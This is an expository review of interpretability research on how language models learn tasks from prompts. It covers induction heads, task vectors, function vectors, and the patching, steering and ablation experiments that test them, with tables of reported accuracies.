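# Task vectors, function vectors and in-context reorganisation of representations in language models

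## In-context learning and how a transformer's internal states are studied

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. It learns to do this in pretraining, when an optimisation procedure adjusts its numerical weights, often billions of them, to fit a very large body of writing. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model, but it can still pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

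Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model computes a single vector from worked examples of a task, and that this vector can make the model perform the task in a prompt without the examples. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, assigned ordinary words to positions on a grid and gave a model a long sequence of those words, ordered by a random path through the grid. The model's internal representations of the words became arranged like the grid.

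Both results leave open whether the model computes something new from the context or retrieves behaviour it already had. They suggest that the model has learned something new from its prompt, but pretraining covers so much text that the prompt may only need to indicate which of many stored abilities applies.

### Learning from a prompt

Hendel and colleagues illustrate in-context learning with the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". Each input-output pair is a demonstration, and the final input, Corn, is the query. Given only the query (a zero-shot prompt), the model could not infer that the user wants a colour rather than, say, a plural or a French translation.

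The colour of corn does not appear in this prompt, so the model must have learned it in pretraining. The demonstrations show only how inputs relate to outputs. This looks like task retrieval, in which the prompt selects a task the model learned in training. Suppose the prompt instead paired Apple with 7 and Lime with 2, and then ended with Apple again. This would require task learning, in which the model learns the mapping from the prompt itself, because no training text fixes those pairings.

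The field's vocabulary tends to blur this distinction. In a footnote to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note that "metalearning", another name for in-context learning, implies that the model learns a new ability when it may only be "locating" one. They call this implication controversial.

Researchers also measure in-context learning in different ways. Many studies count correct answers on particular tasks, as in the fruit example. Olsson and colleagues instead compare the model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the true next token a lower probability. This comparison includes every benefit the model gets from earlier text and doesn't isolate any one behaviour, so the mechanism that accounts for most of the fall in loss may not be the one that produces "Yellow".

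### The parts of a transformer

The models in this research are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this process as a running sum at each token position, which they call the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current value of the sum and adds its result back in. After two layers, the stream at one position is

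h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

Here h₀ is the embedding, a₁ and a₂ are the attention outputs of the two layers, and m₁ and m₂ are the outputs of their multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that process each position separately. The value of the stream after a layer is called a hidden state. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, so different layers can keep different information along different directions.

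Only the attention part moves information between positions. It consists of attention heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. At each position, a head computes a query vector (unrelated to the query at the end of a prompt) and compares it with a key vector from every position up to and including the current one. A better match gives a position a larger weight, and the weights sum to one. The head then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. Different weight matrices control which positions a head takes information from and what information it takes.

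After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. In the fruit prompt, the final position holds the arrow after Corn. The demonstrations can affect the answer only through information that attention heads carry to that arrow.

### Reading internal states

A word's hidden state at one point in a prompt reflects the word itself, its neighbours and its position, among other things. Averaging the hidden states from several occurrences of the word keeps what they have in common. Park and colleagues took the 50 most recent tokens, collected each word's hidden states at a chosen layer, and averaged them to get one class mean per word. A class mean describes a tendency across occurrences, but the model makes each prediction from individual hidden states and does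 not need to compute the mean.

A class mean still has thousands of coordinates, so researchers often reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the first two of these directions, called principal components, can reveal a grid or a ring in two dimensions.

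A PCA plot shows where the vectors differ most, but those differences may not be the ones that matter to the model. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that variance alone misses much information that depends on context, and that PCA's requirement that directions be at right angles fits poorly with features that overlap. In recent benchmarks, PCA did worse than most baseline methods at detecting concepts and at steering models towards them. Park and colleagues acknowledge the known pitfalls of PCA plots and supplement theirs with a numerical measure of distance and a preliminary causal test.

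Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the hidden states. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden states contain information that predicts the property, but the model doesn't necessarily use that information. The probe may rely on something that only correlates with the property, or the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. A powerful enough probe can even fit noise, so researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and check how much worse it does.

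Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation deployable in a given context if it causally affects the model's response, and inert if it does not, even when a researcher can decode it. They found that representations of the kind Park and colleagues discovered were largely inert when models had to use them in a further task.

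### Changing internal states

To find out whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers intervene on the hidden states and see whether the output changes.

In patching, researchers run the model twice and copy an internal state from one run into the other. For example, they might copy the hidden state at the last arrow of "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" over the state at the arrow in the bare prompt "Corn →". If the model now answers "Yellow", the copied state was sufficient, together with the rest of the model, to specify the task. The choice of layer affects the interpretation a great deal, because a state from a late layer may already encode the answer for Plum, and patching it would transfer that answer instead of the task. Success also does not prove that the model relies on the same state when the demonstrations are present, because information could reach the output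 by other routes.

Steering is gentler, in that it leaves the existing state in place and adds a vector to it:

h′ = h + αv

The number α scales the added vector v. Researchers commonly compute v by averaging the hidden states in one condition and subtracting the average in another. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where the difference between a model's average state on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers yields a vector that can strongly alter how often the model refuses. A change in the output shows that the direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it that way, since the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through an unintended path.

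Adding any sufficiently large vector to a model's internal state might change its predictions, so steering experiments need controls. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, steered a model between two invented graphs, then repeated the test with other vectors of the same length and with vectors built from shuffled labels. Only the original vectors changed the predictions as intended.

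Ablation works in the opposite direction, by taking something away. Researchers can set a head's output to zero, or replace it with its average so that the later layers still receive a typical value. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the researchers did this for one connection at a time in a small two-layer transformer and measured how far each replacement shifted the predicted probabilities. It is also possible to remove a single direction w from a hidden state and leave the rest intact:

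h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

A drop in performance indicates that the model depended on what the researchers removed, provided the removal did not damage anything else. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because large models often hold the same information in several places and one head can compensate for the loss of another. According to Barez and colleagues, the sets of components researchers identify typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

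### The induction circuit

The best-understood mechanism of in-context learning is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues first worked out in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers to predict that whatever followed a token earlier in the sequence will follow it again. After "apple bird milk apple", for example, it predicts "bird".

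The previous-token head comes first. At every position, it attends one step back and copies the identity of the preceding token into the current position. Each position then holds two pieces of information:

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple | nothing, as no word comes before it |
| 2 | bird | "apple came before" |
| 3 | milk | "bird came before" |
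| 4 | apple | "milk came before" |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 4, its query vector represents the current token, "apple", and the key vectors represent the information in the right-hand column. The query therefore matches the key at position 2, where the added information is "apple came before". It does not match the key for the earlier "apple" at position 1, because the keys encode each token's predecessor and not the token itself. The head attends to position 2 and copies "bird" from there, which raises the score of "bird" as the next word.

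The order of the layers is essential because the induction head needs the information about predecessors before it can make its comparison. Standard transformers with a single layer therefore do not form induction heads. The circuit traced in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* ran mainly through the first layer's MLP, which an induction head does not strictly need, but it performed essentially the same computation.

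This procedure does not depend on what the words mean, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). Using random sequences excludes heads that only attend to likely continuations learned in pretraining. The circuit is also hard to classify as either computing or retrieving, because the model learns the procedure in pretraining but takes the association between apple and bird entirely from the prompt.

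It is less certain how much in-context learning the circuit explains. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed abruptly early on, in the same period that in-context learning improved. In-context learning, measured as the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, grew from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 and stayed there. It also improved in a one-layer model when they altered the architecture so that the model could match on preceding tokens. Ablating induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning.

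They had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational. Another ability that depends on combining layers could have formed in the same window. Later work has narrowed the claim further. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats the heads that carry function vectors as a separate mechanism. Function vectors are compact representations of a task, which Todd, Li and colleagues identified in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023).

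In the grid prompt from the opening findings, a long random walk repeats the same neighbouring pairs of words, so the circuit can often produce a valid next word by literal copying, without any representation of the grid as a whole. Copying fails in the fruit prompt because the last token is an arrow, and the earlier arrows were followed by Red and Green, both wrong for corn. Searching for the longer stretch "Corn →" finds no match because Corn has not appeared before.

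Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models may also match text that is only loosely similar. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that met the strict definition and also took part in translation or matched abstract patterns. In lines like "purple frog: 2", the number depended on the categories of the two words, and one such head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. Even this looser matching would lead from Corn back to Red or Green. To produce Yellow, the model has to extract the relation the demonstrations share and apply it to a word they do not contain.

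## Task vectors: one internal state that stands for the examples

To answer "Yellow" in the fruit prompt, a model could compare Corn with each demonstration again at every layer. Hendel and colleagues propose something simpler. They argue that the model first condenses the demonstrations into a single vector, the task vector, and then uses that vector to process the query. With S for the demonstrations, x for the query and T for the transformer, their claim is

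T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here A turns S into a vector θ, and f takes x and θ and produces the output.

The idea comes from statistical learning theory, where a learning algorithm chooses one function from a fixed set, the hypothesis class. For a linear classifier, the class contains every function of the form θ · x, and training picks θ. In a language model, the pretrained weights fix f, so the demonstrations can only pick θ. This is compatible with both task retrieval and task learning. The class might contain little more than the tasks the model learned in pretraining. Or it might be as flexible as the set of linear functions, in which case picking θ would count as learning in the ordinary sense.

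The architecture does not guarantee either half of the equation. Attention heads update the state at the final arrow in every layer, and they can read Corn as well as the demonstrations. A vector from that position might therefore be specific to corn, or already contain "Yellow". The later layers can also read the demonstrations directly, so they need not depend on θ at all.

### Separating the vector from the query

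Hendel and colleagues rule out both possibilities by patching a state from one run into another. The first run is on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where Plum is a dummy query that stands in for the real one. They take the state at the last arrow after layer L, which serves as θ, and insert it at the same layer of a separate run on "Corn →" alone. The remaining layers then run as usual.

Corn was not in the first prompt, so the saved state contains no information about it. The second run cannot attend to the demonstrations because they are not in its prompt. Patching also deletes any information about Corn that had accumulated at the arrow in the first L layers, so the later layers have to retrieve it again from Corn's position.

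The researchers also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy, but this performed poorly.

They chose L by trying different layers on a development set and keeping the most accurate one. If L is very early, the arrow has not yet collected much from the demonstrations, and if it is very late, few layers remain to look up Corn. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, although these have 32, 40 and 60 layers.

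### How much accuracy survives

The experiments covered 18 tasks with single-token answers, in four groups: simple operations on letters and lists, translation, grammar, and factual knowledge. The seven models had between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters. On average, patching in θ preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy each model reached with demonstrations. Without demonstrations or a vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

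The averages hide a good deal of variation, as these results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model show:

| Task | Query alone | Query with θ | Query with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Last item of a list | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
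| First item of a list | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row is weak evidence for a task vector, because the model usually gave the first item anyway. By contrast, the smallest model's accuracy in translating English into Spanish was 0.76 with demonstrations but only 0.26 with the vector.

In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) reran the 18 tasks on five of the same models and found a similar overall pattern. An extracted vector raised average accuracy from 12.5% with no demonstrations to 75.8%. This was higher than with one demonstration (64.3%) but lower than with five (86.8%) or fifteen (90.8%).

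All 18 tasks are short, and a model could plausibly have seen each of them in pretraining. The method works less well when the model needs several demonstrations to identify an arbitrary rule. *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports near-chance accuracy on a rule that sorted strings by length.

### What the vector contains

If θ represents the task, it should stay much the same when the demonstrations and the dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues varied both to compute 50 vectors per task in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to those for other tasks. Each task's vectors also formed a separate cluster in a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map designed to keep near neighbours together.

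The clusters do not by themselves show that the vectors encode the task, because a vector that recorded only the subject matter of the prompt would cluster in much the same way. Every prompt for the capitals task contains countries and cities, and every prompt for the French task contains French words. The patching results are better evidence, because a record of the subject matter would not be enough to produce the right capital.

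The researchers also applied the model's final conversion from hidden states to token scores directly to θ and listed the highest-scoring tokens. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the list for the French-to-English task included "English" and "translate", and the list for the previous-letter task included "alphabet" and "preceding". None of these words appeared in the prompts, so θ seems to encode a description of the task that the model inferred.

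Other lists fit that interpretation less well. For country capitals, GPT-J produced mostly city names, such as London, Paris and Berlin, which are possible answers rather than descriptions of the task. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model produced mostly single letters for the same task, and mostly common short words such as "in" and "and" for French-to-English translation.

A vector can encode a task even when it decodes to unrelated tokens. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained vectors to induce tasks and found that effective ones from early layers decoded to random tokens. They then estimated how the later layers transform such a vector and found the transformation close to linear. It mainly rotated early vectors towards the directions of the answer words, after which they decoded to words related to the task. Much of the vectors' effect depended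 on attention heads, and disabling the most important tenth of heads reduced accuracy far more than disabling a random tenth.

### Does the model rely on the vector?

The patched run contains no demonstrations, so its success shows only that θ can replace them. To find out what happens when both are present, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of one task and patched in a vector from another task with the same kind of input. For example, the demonstrations might map each letter to the next one, while the vector came from a prompt that turned letters into capitals. For the query "b", the correct answer is "c" under the demonstrated task and "B" under the vector's task.

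| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the injected vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no injection | Accuracy on the injected task, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past | Present to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly followed the vector. Hendel and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on θ and largely disregards the demonstrations once θ is in place. The list tasks are the weakest evidence of the three cases, because models often return the first item even without demonstrations. The other two are stronger evidence, since the models almost never produced capitals or gerunds without demonstrations.

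The experiment still doesn't fully support the conclusion. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes evidence that a state is sufficient to produce a behaviour from evidence that it is necessary to maintain it, and neither implies the other.

Information from the demonstrations may normally reach the answer by two routes, one through the arrow's state at layer L and the other through later heads that read the demonstrations again. The conflict experiment puts a strong contrary signal on the first route, and the output usually follows it. The second route could still contribute in an ordinary run, where the two agree, and might be enough by itself. To test this, one could leave the demonstrations in place and replace the arrow's state with one that carries no task. If the model still performed the demonstrated task, the vector would not be necessary.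 Hendel and colleagues report no such test.

Work on steering also makes it plausible that the vector outweighs the demonstrations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models examples and added vectors as two influences on how strongly a model favours a concept, such as a persona. In this account, the log-odds of the concept rise linearly with the strength of the vector. Examples shift the same log-odds, so a strong enough vector can cancel opposing evidence from the examples. Those experiments added a vector to the existing state, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced the state, which gives the injected task a further advantage.

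Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) tested the second route more directly by cutting it. In *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, they gave models example translations between English and French and blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. Translation failed when they blocked it from the early layers. In the 32-layer LLaMA model, blocking it from about layer 18 onwards did little harm to translation into French, and the same was true from about layer 14 for translation into English. Blocking attention to the sentence being translated as well did much more damage, and LLaMA never recovered its normal performance. The later layers therefore depended on the query but only a little on the examples, as f(x; θ) would predict.

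This supports the division into two stages, but not the claim that a single vector carries all the task information between them. In these experiments, that information could be stored at any position in the query sentence, and the early layers could attend to the examples again for each new word of the translation.

Yang and colleagues found evidence against a single interchangeable vector. They inserted an extracted vector at the model's middle layer while it processed a prompt that still contained eight demonstrations of the same task. Accuracy across seven tasks fell from just under 80% to 56.12%. The vector and the demonstrations represented the same task, so a conflict between tasks cannot explain the drop. The most likely explanation is that the state the model builds for the current query contains useful information that a state built for a different query lacks.

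### Weight-space vectors and soft prompts

Hendel and colleagues borrowed the term "task vector" from Ilharco and colleagues, who had used it for a direction in the space of a model's weights. Researchers compute that direction by fine-tuning a model on a task and subtracting the original weights from the new ones. Adding the difference to the weights changes how the model handles every prompt. The task vectors in this section change one hidden state during one run and leave the weights unchanged.

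A soft prompt is a series of artificial token embeddings that researchers train on a task and insert into the model's input. Like a task vector, it directs a fixed model towards a task. But an optimiser produces a soft prompt over many training steps, whereas the model computes a task vector in a single pass through the demonstrations, so only task vectors can reveal how in-context learning works. The placement of a soft prompt also affects its performance. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, soft prompts averaged 70.1% on the 18 tasks when placed before the prompt and 83.9% when placed after it.

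### Judging a substitute for the examples

Most studies judge task vectors by accuracy, which can make them look more effective than they are. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested the method of Hendel and colleagues on eight text classification benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's accuracy was 63.48% with neither demonstrations nor a task vector, 70.75% with the vector, and 82.66% with demonstrations. The vector therefore achieved about 86% of the accuracy reached with demonstrations, but only 38% of the improvement over the baseline. That share of the improvement is 81% when calculated from the averages that Ding and colleagues report on the original 18 tasks.

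Accuracy also records only which answer comes out on top. Suppose that demonstrations lead a model to give "positive" a probability of 90% for some film review, and a vector leads it to give 55%. Both count as correct, although the vector has reproduced the effect of the demonstrations poorly. Kwon and colleagues propose to compare the full distributions:

d = average over queries x of D_KL( P_demonstrations(· | x) ‖ P_vector(· | x) )

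D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the second departs from the first. For the film review it is about 0.29. The calculation covers only the task's possible labels and does not require the right answers. Across four extraction methods, four benchmarks and two models, lower d correlated with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6.

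The criterion suits the scientific question better than accuracy does, because a vector that stands for the demonstrations should also reproduce their mistakes. This is a drawback for practical use, because a vector that corrected those mistakes would score worse.

Kwon and colleagues then designed a method to make d small. They ran 256 unlabelled queries with and without demonstrations and recorded how the final hidden state changed. From these pairs they fitted a matrix W that predicts the change from the state without demonstrations, h:

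v = W h(x)

This raised average accuracy to about 75%, the highest of the extraction methods they compared, with a d of 0.147. When they instead used the same vector for every query, accuracy was 55.72%, lower than with no vector at all, and d was 0.694. They conclude that the substitute has to depend on the query.

The better performance of W h(x) does not refute the original decomposition, in which A(S) is independent of x, because the two methods intervene at different depths. Kwon and colleagues add their vector after the last layer, where only the conversion into token scores remains. A fixed vector there raises or lowers each label's score by the same amount for every query, so it cannot help distinguish good reviews from bad ones. When a fixed vector is inserted halfway through the model, the many remaining layers can still combine it with the query. The result does not support the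 decomposition either, because W h(x) depends on the query and performs part of the computation that Hendel and colleagues assign to f.

The method also recovered less of the gain from demonstrations when answers were long. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demonstrations raised accuracy from 22.33% to 49.67%, while the best variant of the fitted matrix reached 28.56%.

### Training a vector to replace the examples

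An extracted vector might perform poorly because no single vector can replace the demonstrations, or because copying a hidden state is a crude way to find one that can. To distinguish these explanations, Yang and colleagues added a vector at one layer while the model processed prompts without demonstrations, and trained it by gradient descent to make the correct answers more probable. At the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trained vector averaged 83.49% accuracy across seven tasks, compared with 37.80% for the extracted vector and just under 80% for eight demonstrations.

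A single vector can thus work as well as the demonstrations on these tasks, but it may encode something narrower than the task itself. When Yang and colleagues applied a vector trained on one true-or-false language task to other tasks, it worked to some extent on a second task with the same two labels (46.21%) and on almost none of the others. Much of the vector's direction seems to encode which words are acceptable answers.

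Some methods combine extraction with training. *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings* (2025) takes attention head outputs from prompts with demonstrations, as function vectors do, and trains only how strongly to inject each one. Ding and colleagues found that this method scored 91.0% on the 18 original tasks, about the same as the 90.8% from fifteen demonstrations. The model's own states evidently contain enough information to do these tasks when the right parts are selected.

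Ding and colleagues' own method, STAVE, trains two vectors and adds them to the input embeddings. One is added to the final token and the words that introduce the answer, and the other to the remaining eligible tokens of the prompt. They train both on prompts with and without demonstrations, using up to 256 labelled queries per task. STAVE averaged 91.5%, slightly more than prompting with fifteen demonstrations. Its success shows how well a model can perform with a small intervention, but it doesn't explain how demonstrations work, because STAVE learns from far more answers than a fifteen-example prompt contains.

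Ding and colleagues tested Idefics2, a model that takes both images and text, on questions about pictures. Without the trained vectors, the correct first token often ranked highest among the task's possible answers, yet the model almost never produced it. Adding only the vector for the final tokens was enough to make the model answer, while adding only the other vector improved the ranking but rarely changed the output. This suggests that, in this case, the model already had much of what it needed to answer, and the intervention mainly determined what kind of output it gave.

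## Function vectors: the attention heads that carry the task

A task vector includes everything the model has added to the hidden state, whether or not it concerns the task. Todd and colleagues, working at the same time as Hendel and colleagues, looked for the components that supply the task information. They traced much of it to a small set of attention heads (10 of the 448 in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters). The sum of these heads' average outputs on a task is the task's function vector. Adding it to a hidden state can make the model perform the task without demonstrations.

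In their first experiment, Todd and colleagues still used whole hidden states. They ran GPT-J on many antonym prompts, averaged the hidden states at the final position after layer 12, and added this average at the same layer while the model processed a single new word. The model then gave the antonym 24.3% of the time. The average state therefore encodes something about the task, but it also encodes the layout of the prompt, among other things. They narrowed the search to attention heads, which carry information from the demonstrations to the final position.

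### Finding the heads

The method compares prompts that demonstrate a task with prompts that fail to. First, the researchers collect prompts with ten demonstrations of a task t that the model completes correctly. They record the output of each head a at the final token and average it over 100 such prompts:

ā_t = (1/|P_t|) Σ a(p), summed over the prompts p in the set P_t

Each prompt has a different query, so information about any one answer mostly averages out, while information that the prompts share remains.

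Next, they shuffle the answers, so "tall → short, early → late, open → closed, hot →" might become "tall → late, early → closed, open → short, hot →". The words and layout stay the same, but the pairs no longer show a consistent relation, so the model gives "cold" a lower probability.

Finally, they run the shuffled prompt again with one change. At the final token, they replace the output of a single head with ā_t, its average from the good prompts. If that head carries the task, the right answer should become more probable. The size of the rise is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE):

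CIE(a | p̃) = P(y | p̃, a := ā_t) − P(y | p̃)

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, y is the right answer, and a := ā_t marks the replacement. Averaging over the shuffled prompts of each task, and then over all the tasks in the set T, gives the average indirect effect (AIE):

AIE(a) = (1/|T|) Σ_t (1/|P̃_t|) Σ_p̃ CIE(a | p̃)

Here is the calculation for one head, with invented numbers:

| Task | Right answer | Probability in the shuffled prompt | Probability after the replacement | CIE |
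|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | cold | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Antonyms | slow | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Capitals | Paris | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Capitals | Lima | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

The mean effect is 0.15 for antonyms and 0.05 for capitals, so the head's AIE is 0.10.

The researchers repeat this for every head and keep the heads with the highest AIE as the set A. The function vector for task t is the sum of their average outputs:

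v_t = Σ ā_t, summed over the heads a in A

The heads in A are the same for every task, and only their average outputs change between tasks. If A contained two heads, with average outputs of (0.5, 1.0) and (1.5, −0.5) on antonym prompts, the antonym vector would be their sum, (2.0, 0.5).

Most of the selected heads are in the early-middle layers. At the final token they attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, which in the fruit prompt would be Red and Green rather than Apple and Lime. On most of the 18 tasks that Todd and colleagues used to choose the heads in GPT-J, adding more than about ten heads helped little. They used 100 of the 5,120 heads in the largest model they tested, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

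The ranking could still miss some relevant heads. It scores heads one at a time, so two heads that restore the task only when combined may both score low. It also averages over tasks, so a head that matters a lot for one task can rank below a head that matters a little for all of them.

### What the vector can do

To test a function vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the hidden state at the final token, about a third of the way through the model. The vector is a sum of attention head outputs from several layers, but it can be added at a single layer because neighbouring layers use the residual stream in similar ways.

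The main tests covered six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, country capitals, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. The table shows average accuracy, first in prompts with shuffled demonstrations and then in zero-shot prompts.

| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J with the average hidden state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J with the function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
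| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX with the function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 with the function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

These tests include only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so the percentages measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers, not how well the model does the task overall. When Todd and colleagues repeated the zero-shot tests on GPT-J without this filter, accuracy was slightly lower on a few tasks and about the same on the rest.

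Zero-shot prompts are a stricter test than shuffled demonstrations. GPT-J answered 39.1% of queries correctly with shuffled demonstrations alone, because these still show what kind of word to produce, and the model can sometimes guess the task from that. Adding the vector raised accuracy on these prompts to 90.8%, but accuracy with the vector was only 57.5% when the prompt contained just the query. The vector seems to specify the relation between input and output better than it specifies everything else the demonstrations convey.

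With the vector, zero-shot accuracy on 34 further tasks averaged 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2. The vector had little effect on GPT-J in tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, finding synonyms and matching athletes to their sports.

Todd and colleagues also tested whether the vector works in prompts laid out differently from the originals. They tried 20 other layouts, which changed the labels and punctuation, for instance from "Q:" and "A:" to "Input:" and "Output:". GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy with the vector fell to 40.0%, but was still above the 6.2% it scored without the vector. Accuracy with the vector varied a good deal between layouts.

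They then inserted words into ordinary sentences and added the vector at the end of the sentence and at every token the model generated after it. The results below show how often GPT-J produced the antonym of the inserted word x within five tokens:

| Sentence to complete | Without the vector | With the antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
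| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last sentence is a prompt for a synonym, and the vector overrides it more than half the time. With the French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated the word and then continued in French. The demonstrations contained only single words and their translations, so this vector must encode something broader than word-by-word translation, perhaps a general tendency to produce French.

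### Why the vector is more than a list of likely words

A simpler explanation would be that the vector just makes certain words more probable. The capitals vector might raise the scores of all capital cities, and the model would then pick Paris because it already associates Paris with France. Another possibility is that the vector is a fixed offset between word representations, like those long known from word embeddings, where adding the same vector to "France" and "Japan" moves each towards its capital.

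Antonyms rule out the fixed offset. Suppose that adding v to the embedding of "big" gives "small". Since "big" is also the antonym of "small", adding v again has to lead back to "big":

big + v = small and small + v = big, so 2v = 0

A single function vector makes GPT-J produce antonyms in both directions, from "big" to "small" and from "small" to "big". Simple addition can't explain this, because a single offset that turned each word's vector into the other's would have to be zero, and the two vectors would then be the same. The later layers must therefore combine the function vector with the query in some other way.

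Function vectors work best when Todd and colleagues add them in early or middle layers. Their effect drops sharply in later layers, after about layer 48 of 80 in the largest Llama 2 model. This supports the view that the vectors trigger a computation in the middle layers, since they would then have to be added before that computation happens. If they instead acted directly on the scores of output words, they would still work when added near the end, because the residual stream would carry them to the output unchanged.

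Todd and colleagues tested whether the vector only promotes certain words by decoding each function vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The top tokens for the capitals vector were cities such as Moscow and Bangkok, and those for the past-tense vector included "received" and "changed". The antonym vector gave words that suggest opposition, such as "counterpart" and "negate", and the French vector gave nonsense.

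They then used an optimiser to build new vectors. Some decoded to the same top 100 tokens as the originals, with almost exactly the same relative probabilities. Others decoded to the same probabilities for all roughly 50,000 tokens. If the decoded words were all that mattered, the rebuilt vectors should have worked as well as the originals.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from the top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
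|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Matching the top 100 tokens usually fails because it leaves most of the vector undetermined. A hidden state in GPT-J has thousands of coordinates, so many different vectors give the same relative scores to those 100 tokens. These vectors can differ in directions that barely affect the scores but do affect the middle layers. The country-capital task is the main exception, perhaps because a list of cities is nearly enough to specify it.

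The last column complicates the conclusion, because matching the full vocabulary restored most of the vector's effect for antonyms and French. Much of the necessary information therefore does appear in the decoded probabilities, but it is spread over thousands of unlikely words. Still, no rebuilt vector did as well as the original.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors represent tasks, it might be possible to combine them into vectors for new tasks. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists of words. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model could copy the first item (Italy), name its capital (Rome), copy the last item (France), or name the last item's capital (Paris). They extracted vectors for the first three tasks and calculated a vector for the fourth:

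v(last capital) = v(last copy) + v(first capital) − v(first copy)

Subtracting the "first copy" vector from the "first capital" vector should leave the step from country to capital, and adding "last copy" should apply that step to the last item. Tests on GPT-J compared the calculated vector with ten demonstrations of the combined task and with a function vector extracted from those demonstrations. The tests included all queries, even those the model could not answer with demonstrations.

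| Task, applied to the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
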